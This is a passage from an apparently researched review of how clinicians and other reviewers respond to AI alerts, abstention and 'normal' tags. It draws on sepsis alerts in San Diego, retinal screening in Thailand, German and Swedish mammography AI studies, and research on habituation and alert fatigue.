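Both departments used the system, so the study had no comparison group over the same months and relied on a before-and-after design. Boussina and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the previous 705 days, accounting for season, patient numbers, severity of illness and other factors, and used it to forecast monthly death rates without the alert. The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so only 0.8 percentage points of the estimated benefit are a fall from the earlier rate. The other 1.1 points depend on the forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the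 study ran through a winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse, but a different forecast would have given a different estimate of the benefit.

Sisson (2024), in *Research looks at AI for early detection of sepsis*, reports that deaths fell significantly at the Hillcrest hospital but did not change significantly at the one in La Jolla, which provides more specialised care. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients in La Jolla may have had other illnesses that limited what prompt treatment could achieve. If so, nurses there could have followed every alert without much effect on deaths.

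A closer measure of staff behaviour is how often patients received the full set of recommended sepsis care, which includes blood tests, antibiotics and fluids. This rose at both hospitals, to 53.4% overall, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. The increase doesn't show that nurses were responding to the alerts, because the hospitals had also spent six months preparing staff with surveys and teaching sessions. Boussina and colleagues think the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general.

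Kwong and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefit may not last. They write that a sudden change can raise awareness at first, but people are prone to fatigue and complacency, so the system needs longer follow-up. Nurses received frequent feedback throughout the study, which may have helped them keep responding. Kwong and colleagues add that the nurses may have responded well partly because they knew researchers were observing them.

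### Did abstention keep the alerts credible?

Boussina argued in Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) that a model that declines to judge unfamiliar patients avoids some of the false alarms that lead staff to ignore true alerts. The argument is reasonable, but the study did not test it, because every nurse used the version that abstains.

The low number of alerts could explain the steady responses, even without abstention. If abstention did cut false alarms by 78%, and four out of five COMPOSER alerts were false, as earlier tests roughly found, then without abstention the two departments would have had about 900 alerts a month, or six per nurse. Nurses might well have kept answering those, since each would still have received fewer than two a week.

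Other choices by the hospitals also helped keep alerts rare and manageable. They sent none for patients already receiving the recommended sepsis care. Brooks (2024), in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, reports that emergency nurses there look after at most four patients each, while a doctor may have more than a dozen and already receives many pop-up notifications. Nurses also helped design the alert, which may have made them more willing to use it.

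Abstention seems not to have shown staff where the model was weak. Boussina and colleagues describe a warning that appears only when the risk score passes the threshold, and they mention no message for indeterminate cases. Doctors saw a small blue cross in the record, but this too appeared only for high-risk patients. When no alert appeared, the nurse could not tell whether the model had judged the patient to be at low risk or had made no judgement.

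Shashikumar and colleagues noticed this difficulty in 2021. They wrote that it wasn't obvious how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score, and suggested sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that too little data, for example, might prompt a recommendation for more tests. They also hoped the label would prevent false reassurance when a patient's score is low only because measurements are missing, but that requires someone to see the label. In San Diego, abstention apparently just filtered alerts, which could make the remaining alerts more believable but couldn't prompt a nurse to check the patients the model had been unable to assess.

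### San Diego after the first five months

By April 2024, all of the health system's emergency departments were using COMPOSER, with plans to extend it to other wards. One of its developers, Shamim Nemati, told Sisson about a revision that would make the model's uncertainty visible. When uncertainty was high, a message would ask the nurse to take a fresh set of vital signs. This would give the nurse something useful to do about a doubtful case, but it would also add messages.

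Another revision handles uncertainty without showing it to nurses. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model that reads doctors' notes. When the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a range in which many alerts are false, the system searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. It then sends an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert without this step.

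In a test on live patient data in May and June 2024, the positive predictive value was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both versions caught about 71% of the patients with sepsis. If nurses ignore alerts mainly because most are false, this improvement could help a lot. But the test ran in silent mode, with alerts hidden from staff, so it could not measure whether nurses responded differently.

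The 25.1% is slightly higher than the 22.6% from late 2023 and the roughly 20% from the tests before launch, although the researchers selected patients differently each time. The original system's alerts had therefore probably not become less accurate. Neither this paper nor the 2024 press reports say whether nurses were still responding to the alerts as they had in the first five months.

### When abstention creates work

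In San Diego, abstention created no extra work for nurses because they didn't see it, but in Thailand it did. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines a Google system used there to check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses took the photographs and sent them away for assessment, which could take up to ten weeks. The new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

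To protect its accuracy, the system rejected photographs below a certain quality. Image quality is only a rough substitute for the model's own uncertainty, since a slightly blurred photograph may be easy to interpret and a sharp one may be ambiguous. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), nurses often took photographs in poor light, sometimes for dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A nurse working at that speed could get several rejections in an hour, which is more than the number of alerts the average San Diego nurse got in a month.

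After each rejection, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected photograph. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get a result. A better photograph solves the problem, but editing may only get a poor one past the check, and the model then makes a prediction that the check was meant to prevent.

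These nurses could not ignore the abstention, but that did not make them agree with it. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed staff on regular visits to the 11 clinics over eight months. That would have been long enough to see whether nurses became more accepting of rejections or better at getting around them, but the published accounts do not describe such a change.

The researchers changed what happened after a rejection. In Beede (2020), *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the lead researcher explains that eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey and gave the doubtful cases to people who could often resolve them. Mammography software that gives no prediction on doubtful images likewise leaves them to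 radiologists. Both arrangements direct experts' attention to doubtful cases, which COMPOSER's hidden label could not do, but they also take up specialists' time, which was already scarce in Thailand.

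## Do reviewers look less carefully at the cases a model marks as safe?

Reviewers spend less time on cases that a model marks as safe. In German breast screening, radiologists spent about half as long on mammograms the model tagged "normal" as on those it gave no prediction for. It is much harder to tell whether they missed cancers they would otherwise have found, because a missed cancer may go undetected for two years. There is even less evidence on whether attention to these cases keeps falling over months.

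### Three kinds of mammogram

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either sees something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case in a "consensus conference" and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

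The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, sorts examinations by how suspicious they look. Vara set the thresholds so that about 60% would count as confidently normal and 1.5% as confidently suspicious. The confidently normal ones carry a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist. For the confidently suspicious ones, the software shows nothing until the radiologist has read the images. If the radiologist calls one of these unsuspicious, an alert known as the safety net marks the suspicious region and prompts a second look. The radiologist can accept or reject the alert.

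The model makes no prediction for the remaining examinations, nearly 40%, because it is not confident either way. The nurses in San Diego could not tell an abstention from a low risk score, but here the radiologist can tell from the missing tag that the model has not cleared the case.

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software. Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer. In this group of 260,739 women, the safety net alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every eleven alerts.

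Because the safety net appears only after a radiologist's first decision, researchers could use it to measure relative AI reliance, the share of correctable mistakes that people correct. This share would be 204 divided by the sum of 204 and the number of cancers among the 1,156 rejected alerts. That number is unknown, so the share can't be calculated yet, but it would be about 95% if 1% of the rejected alerts had marked a real cancer and about 78% if 5% had.

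Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, a 17.6% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). These estimates adjust for who read the images and whether the model had tagged them. The 204 safety-net cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so they could account for most of the gain. The higher overall detection rate is therefore little evidence of how carefully radiologists read the images tagged "normal".

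### Is a faster reading a less careful one?

The median reading time was 16 seconds for normal-tagged examinations, 30 seconds for those without a prediction and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. Only Vara's viewer recorded these times, so nobody knows how long the same images would have taken without the tag. Images the model classifies as clearly normal are probably quick for people to read too. The viewer also let radiologists work through a list of only normal-tagged examinations, so some of the speed was intended.

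It makes sense for radiologists to read normal-tagged images faster, since so few contain cancer. In the AI group, radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700 normal-tagged examinations, compared with one in 64 of the rest. They spent an average of 39 seconds reading each normal-tagged examination and 67 seconds reading each of the others. If both readers took that long, they spent about 170 hours on normal-tagged examinations for every cancer they found there, and less than two and a half hours per cancer on the rest.

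Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations. The detection rate in the AI group would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled. A hospital short of radiologists could reasonably want them to spend even less time on these images based on these figures, though the calculation can't include cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed.

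### The cancers behind the "normal" tag

The model also assessed the control group's images, but the radiologists reading them did not use its predictions in their reports. This allows a comparison of examinations the model tagged as normal, with and without AI support.

| Normal-tagged examinations | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 8,032 (51.9 per 1,000) | 5,454 (50.9 per 1,000) |
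| Recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Cancer found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

Radiologists found cancer in these examinations little more than half as often with AI support as without it. They may have been less vigilant, but several other things could also explain the difference.

The counts are small. If the 45 cancers had been spread evenly over all normal-tagged examinations, the AI group would have had about 27 instead of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifteen.

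The two groups also differed because radiologists chose which viewer to use. Some read the normal-tagged images in Vara's viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a normal-tagged image might also have switched to enlarge the images, which would have moved some cancers into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for how viewer choice varied by tag and reader, but the counts in the table are raw. The adjustment also would not remove the effect of switching prompted by what a radiologist saw in the image.

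The referral figures don't fit the idea that radiologists simply skimmed images tagged normal. Skimming should have led them to send fewer of these images to the consensus conference, but the AI group sent slightly more, and recalled more women too. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag might reduce unnecessary recalls by making radiologists more willing to accept that an image is normal, but these raw figures don't show that either. However, in 59% of the AI group's examinations only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer, so the other reader's referrals could have hidden a decline in referrals by the reader who used it.

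Even if reduced attention explained the whole gap, it would account for a modest number of cancers. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the cases tagged as safe, 16 more than it did. The safety net led to 204 diagnoses in the same group. A screening programme might accept that trade-off, though it would want to know whether the 16 were slow-growing or dangerous.

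### A randomized test with coloured boxes

PRAIM can't separate the effect of the tag from the effect of the image itself. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) could, because it randomly assigned its 120 participants to see uncertainty cues or not. The participants corrected boxes that a model had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in street photographs. Such boxes are used to train self-driving cars. A model can be confident that an object is a car and still put the edges of the box in the wrong place.

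Each participant worked on 15 photographs. Half saw plain boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders coloured from blue (low uncertainty about the box's position) to red (high uncertainty). The colours display the model's own uncertainty, but they also work like selective flagging because the red boxes stand out. The instructions were to pay particular attention to uncertain boxes while still checking all of them.

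Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues scored each box by the area it shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. The model's own boxes averaged 86.9%. Participants raised this to 88.3% without the colours and 89.0% with them, and the colours cut the average time per photograph from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds. Both benefits were small, and the time saving was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants (p = 0.086). After adjustment for the boxes' initial quality, the gain in quality remained only on the medium and difficult photographs.

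The colours had a clearer effect on which boxes people changed. Without the colours, participants were more likely to adjust boxes with low model uncertainty, even though most of those already fitted well. With the colours, they were more likely to adjust boxes with high uncertainty and left more of the low-uncertainty boxes alone. Because the assignment was random, the colours must have caused this shift.

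Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that people may take a blue border as an endorsement and skip the box. They point out that leaving blue boxes alone is rational if the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, and a harmful bias if they are not. The experiment can't show how many boxes people skipped, because someone who inspects a box and finds it correct leaves the same record as someone who never looks at it. The number of badly placed blue boxes each group left uncorrected would be a more informative measure.

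Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest occasionally asking people to explicitly review some low-uncertainty boxes, and monitoring how often people correct such boxes. A falling correction rate could mean that the model has improved or that people have stopped looking, so someone would still have to check a sample of the boxes independently. Their study took about 20 minutes per participant, and they call for longer ones to see whether people come to rely too much on the colours.

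### Searching for something that is almost never there

A "normal" tag could also make reviewers less careful even if they don't trust the model, because it groups together images that rarely contain a cancer. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as hard to reduce.

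*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

One explanation is that people stop searching sooner. When targets are rare, people conclude that nothing is there after inspecting less of the image (*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* calls this a low quitting threshold). They may also get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button and press it too soon.

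The effect appears when expert radiologists do real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a city hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in ordinary work than in the separate session. The radiologists in the separate session may also have tried harder, since people tend to do so when they know they are being tested.

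Not every experiment finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that readers, even novices, were no more likely to miss a lesion when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

PRAIM's tags split the examinations into two groups with very different cancer rates. Radiologists found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women across the whole study, but 0.17 per 1,000 in the normal-tagged group and 14 per 1,000 in the other group. Given the low-prevalence effect, we would expect more misses in the normal-tagged group, where cancer was 36 times rarer than in the study overall, and fewer in the other group, where it was more than twice as common. Since nearly all the cancers were in the other group, the overall effect on detection could well be positive.

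It is uncertain how far the laboratory results apply to a rate of 0.17 per 1,000, which is far below the 1% in the baggage task. A radiologist reading normal-tagged images would go months without finding a cancer. The 110 radiologists in the AI group had only 20 such cancers among them, so most probably never came across one and would have learned from experience that the tag was always right.

The low-prevalence effect also differs from habituation in its timing. It can appear within a single laboratory session and does not necessarily keep growing. A hospital that began measuring vigilance in the second month might therefore see steady results for years and conclude that attention had not declined, when it had fallen in the first few weeks.

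### One reader or two

A second reader is one protection against a hasty first one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among the images did not improve sensitivity beyond what two readers achieved. PRAIM kept both readers for images tagged normal, but the Swedish MASAI trial used only one.

In MASAI, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The score measures cancer risk, so it is not strictly an uncertainty signal, but a low score marks a case as safer, and by design that case gets less human attention.

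*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers without AI. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. These include cancers that a careless reading would miss, but also some that were not visible at screening or had not yet developed.

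| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, and 44% less reading for radiologists. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

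This is better evidence than the German counts, because the groups were randomly assigned and the researchers waited for missed cancers to appear. Giving low-scored images only one reader did not produce a large overall increase in missed cancers. But the published totals combine low-scored and high-scored images, so radiologists could have missed more cancers among the low-scored images while the software helped them catch more among the rest.

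The low-scored images matter a good deal for this outcome. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* ran the software version from MASAI on past mammograms and found that 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader in MASAI.

Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is now running the same software on the control group's images to compare radiologists' performance with and without AI, separately for low-risk and high-risk cases. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. If radiologists using AI do worse on low-scored images, the cause could still be either less careful reading or the lack of a second reader, who would catch some cancers that even a careful first reader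 misses.

### Twenty months and five years

PRAIM lasted 20 months, long enough for attention to change, but Eisemann and colleagues report no results by month. They note that the data come from an early learning phase and that radiologists may behave differently as they become familiar with the software.

Eisemann and colleagues' public data file records each reader's first judgement and whether a safety net alert appeared and was accepted. It dates each screening only to the half-year, but other researchers could still compare, say, late 2021 with late 2022 to see whether radiologists became less likely to call a normal-tagged image suspicious or to accept an alert. No such analysis seems to have appeared.

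The comparison couldn't show whether radiologists sped up, because the file contains no reading times. If their decisions changed, the cause could be a change in attention, but it could also be a loss of unaided skill or the three updates Vara made to its AI models during the study. The average radiologist in the AI group saw only about 20 alerts in the whole study, or one a month, but would have read roughly 2,000 images with a "normal" tag. Repeated exposure is therefore much more of a concern for the tags than for the alerts.

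Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow up interval cancers and rejected alerts after two to three years. The University of Lübeck's project page, *PRAIM*, lists the study as finished in April 2025 and gives only the original paper as its findings. No follow-up appears to have been published yet.

A longer study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), tracked radiologists at an American hospital system for up to five years after it introduced AI in 2019 to look for blood clots in lung scans. When the AI detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the queue with an orange alert. Other scans keep their place and get a grey mark. The marks don't show how confident the model is, so the study is evidence about uncertainty signals only by analogy.

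Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2–3% of the scans where the AI had found none. This figure barely changed over the five years, even as they became much more willing to accept the AI's positive findings. If they had gradually stopped examining unflagged scans, they should have found fewer clots there, unless the AI was also missing more of them.

Although the average stayed steady, the median radiologist's rate of disagreement with negative results fell sharply. Among the radiologists who disagreed most, the rate fell and then partly recovered. Half of the radiologists read no more than about five of these scans a month, so one or two diagnoses a year could greatly change how they rank by rate of disagreement. Nobody knows how many clots both the radiologists and the AI missed.

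These unflagged scans also differed from the German normal-tagged mammograms in two ways that would help keep radiologists attentive. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about one in 56 of the unflagged scans, more than a hundred times the rate of cancer in the German normal-tagged mammograms. And for the typical radiologist, nearly all of the AI's alerts arrived after the scan was open, so a radiologist who saw no alert at first could not assume that the AI had cleared the scan.

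In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool that detects bleeding in the head. Only four agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly when the AI had marked it negative. They had good reason to keep looking, since fewer than half believed that the tool rarely missed important bleeds. The survey also relies on self-report, and a radiologist who ends a search a few seconds early may not notice.

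## Do people learn to ignore flags?

People often act on fewer flags as the weeks pass, though not always. In a three-week experiment with security warnings, the share of risky apps that people rejected fell from 87% to 55%. Over 36 weeks, the share of one kind of alert that doctors replied to fell from about 50% to 35%. But in a group of New York clinics, responses fell from the start for only one of six new reminders, a flu vaccine reminder that probably became less relevant as the season went on.

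The reason responses fall is harder to establish. It matters because a hospital will gain little from making its flags more noticeable if staff ignore them for being wrong.

### Three reasons to ignore a flag

Habituation is the simplest explanation for why people ignore flags. Someone who has seen the same yellow box two hundred times notices it less, even if the box is usually right. Overload depends on what else is happening. A doctor may ignore an alert when it is the fifth in one visit, but read the same alert on a quiet day. People may also ignore flags because they have noticed that most of them are wrong. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and ignoring such flags can be a reasonable use of limited time.

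| Explanation | Expected course over months | What should restore the response |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Falls with repeated exposure and partly recovers after a break | A rest from the flags, or a new appearance |
| Overload | Follows the load, so it stays level if the load does | Fewer flags or less other work at the same time |
| Reasonable response | Changes until people have learned how often the flags are right, then stays level | More accurate flags |

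All three can operate at once, and the response rate alone is seldom enough to tell them apart. If the rate falls for a month and then levels off, reviewers may have finished habituating to the flags, or they may have finished learning how reliable the flags are.

### How often is a flag right?

The third explanation depends on positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that mark real problems, which can be low even for a good detector. PPV follows from sensitivity (the share of real problems that the detector flags), specificity (the share of sound cases that it leaves unflagged), and prevalence (the share of all cases with a real problem).

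$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Suppose 2% of 10,000 cases have a real problem. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 160 of those 200 cases. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 980 of the 9,800 sound cases, so 14% of its 1,140 flags are right. If its specificity is 99%, it flags only 98 sound cases, and 62% of its 258 flags are right. Both versions find the same problems, but a reviewer using the first would see mostly false alarms.

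When flags mark a model's doubtful outputs, the "problem" they are meant to detect is a wrong output, so improving the model makes its flags less reliable. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, while the detector keeps its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In every 10,000 outputs, the detector now flags 40 errors and 995 right answers, and its PPV falls from 14% to 4%. Reviewers who pay less attention to flags after such an update may be responding to a real drop in the flags' reliability.

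A low PPV doesn't by itself justify ignoring flags, because the stakes matter too. At a PPV of 14%, a reviewer checks about seven flags for each problem found. That is worthwhile if catching the problem matters more than the effort of seven checks, as it clearly does for a cancer that would otherwise be missed.

In the laboratory, people adjust quite quickly to an alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alarms that are correct. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, and they decided which containers to repair. In the first experiment, participants could not inspect the containers themselves, and most left a substantial number of alarms unanswered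 when half or fewer were correct.

*Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. The alarm always had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 80%, which produced PPVs from 10% to 90%. Participants answered over 90% of alarms when the PPV was 70% or more. At lower PPVs, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share they believed were correct. Their stated trust in the alarms did not explain this relationship.

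This behaviour is only roughly rational. Participants won two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one. With a PPV of 30%, someone who ignores every alarm gains an average of 0.8 points per alarm, while someone who responds to a random 30% of them gains only 0.32. The participants had clearly learned how reliable the alarms were, but many did not make the best use of that knowledge.

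In the second experiment, participants could look at the data behind an alarm before deciding, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. Making the check harder did not bring the effect back, but the workload from an additional task did affect how people responded. This is fairly good news for radiologists, who can check a flagged scan on their screen, unless too many other scans are waiting.

### Reminders in New York clinics

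*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and "desensitization", the paper's term for habituation. It used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies, which left little room for acceptance to decline further.

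Each additional reminder clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower rate of accepting reminders, so two more would roughly halve it. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference.

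Ancker and colleagues interpret these results as overload, but the result for repeated reminders fits the third explanation at least as well. A doctor who decided in January that a reminder did not apply to a patient learns nothing from seeing it again in March. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it.

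Another result doesn't fit the overload explanation at all. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders, nearly twice the share for each additional warning. Ancker and colleagues suspect that something they did not measure, such as patients taking many medicines, explains this. The same caution applies to the 30% figure, because both results come from comparing clinicians, not from changing how many alerts each one received.

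Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by tracking reminders introduced during the study. Only six ran for at least six months and reached enough clinicians often enough to analyse, with 46 clinicians involved. If clinicians had become habituated, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the 2012 flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 showed this pattern, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

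This is evidence against a steep decline after each new reminder appears, but it doesn't rule out habituation to reminders in general. Someone who gets 4,000 a year may have stopped reading them long before the new one arrived. Acceptance of a new reminder in the same format would then start at the same low level as the others and stay there. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure may have masked such effects.

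### A catheter alert in Singapore

In March 2017, a hospital campus in Singapore introduced an alert that looked different from its other alerts and that none of its doctors had seen before. It warned that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,152 doctors' responses to 66,049 of these alerts up to December 2018 and found that the doctors dismissed 91% of them.

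Doctors also responded faster as they saw more alerts, taking an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth. Over the whole period, they dismissed about 73% of the alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second.

Wang and colleagues modelled dismissal as a habit that each response strengthens or weakens:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + \alpha\,(a_t - H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the doctor's habit strength at alert $t$, which starts at 0. The action $a_t$ is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the habit changes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first dismissal raises $H$ from 0 to 0.1, and ten in a row raise it to 0.65. If the doctor then acts on one alert, $H$ drops only to 0.59, so occasionally acting on an alert only slightly weakens an established habit.

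When a doctor's habit strength was one standard deviation higher, their odds of dismissing the next alert were 64–81% higher. The analysis compared each doctor with themselves, so the result doesn't just reflect some doctors dismissing more alerts than others.

But $H$ is a weighted average of the doctor's own past dismissals, so the finding is that doctors who have recently dismissed these alerts tend to dismiss the next one. Habit would produce this pattern, but so would any lasting reason to dismiss the alerts. For example, a specialist who repeatedly opens a chart to check a heart tracing, but leaves the catheter to someone else, would dismiss the alert every time. The shorter response times are also ambiguous, because people get through a text faster the sixtieth time they see it than the first. The dismissals in under a second are stronger evidence, because nobody could have read the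 alert in that time.

The 91% also overstates how often the alert failed. A dismissed alert came back the next time the doctor opened the patient's record, while an alert that the doctor acted on stopped appearing. A doctor who dismissed it nine times and removed the catheter after the tenth would have a dismissal rate of 90%, even though the alert might have prompted the removal.

### Thirty-six weeks of clinical-trial alerts

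Embi and Leonard (2012) provide the most direct record of responses to alerts declining over months. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, they tracked how 178 doctors responded over 36 weeks to alerts meant to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, each period lasted two weeks, and the rate fell from about 50% to about 35%, where it settled. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as weekly, but a 2.7% fall every week would have brought the rate below 20%.

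Referrals to the trial, which were the purpose of the alerts, fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. Habituation could explain both declines, but a shrinking supply of suitable patients could also explain the drop in referrals. Doctors see many of the same people again, and once they have referred the suitable ones and ruled out others, later alerts are less likely to lead to a referral. Doctors might then keep replying to alerts while referring fewer patients, as they did here.

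Responses declined more steeply among doctors in community practices than among those at universities. According to Health Data Management, Embi and Leonard suggested running such alerts for shorter periods in community practices.

### What a dismissal means

These hospital studies measured clicks, which are an imperfect record of attention. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Several said they clicked through alerts automatically. Some had broken the habit after making a mistake or changing roles, but said it was likely to return once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

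The same doctors also said they dismissed alerts quickly because they recognised them at a glance, often without feeling fatigued. Some of these alerts were still useful because they prompted the doctor to consider something, so a study that counted every fast dismissal as a failure would have misjudged them.

Many dismissals are also correct. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* describes an analysis of more than 157,000 alerts to outpatient providers around Boston. The providers overrode 52% of the alerts, and 53% of those overrides were clinically appropriate. This implies that they wrongly overrode about a quarter of all the alerts, which is serious but less than half the override rate.

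### Warnings that change their appearance

One way to isolate habituation is to change a warning's appearance but not its meaning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) did this in a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, participants installed three apps from an online store on their own phones and ranked them. They did not know that the researchers had built the store.

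Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Participants had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or recording sound at any time. They saw an average of 4.7 lists a day, and a little over a third of the lists included a risky permission. The list always looked the same for 55 participants. The other 47 saw its appearance change each time, across 16 designs, half of them animated.

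Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the third week, the group with the fixed design rejected 55% and the group with changing designs rejected 76%. Because Vance and colleagues assigned the designs at random, the 21-point gap is good evidence that repeating the same design contributed to the decline. The gap accounts for about two thirds of the fixed group's 32-point drop.

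Adherence still fell by 11 points when the design kept changing. Those participants may have habituated to the warnings more slowly, or grown tired of the task. They may also have learned that ignoring the warnings was harmless, because the researchers had made sure all the apps were safe.

Other results from the project also look like habituation. Participants were more likely to reject a risky app after a day or more without warnings. In a separate laboratory experiment, Vance and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements as people viewed warnings on five consecutive days. Attention fell over the week, partly recovered between days, and fell less when the warnings' appearance varied.

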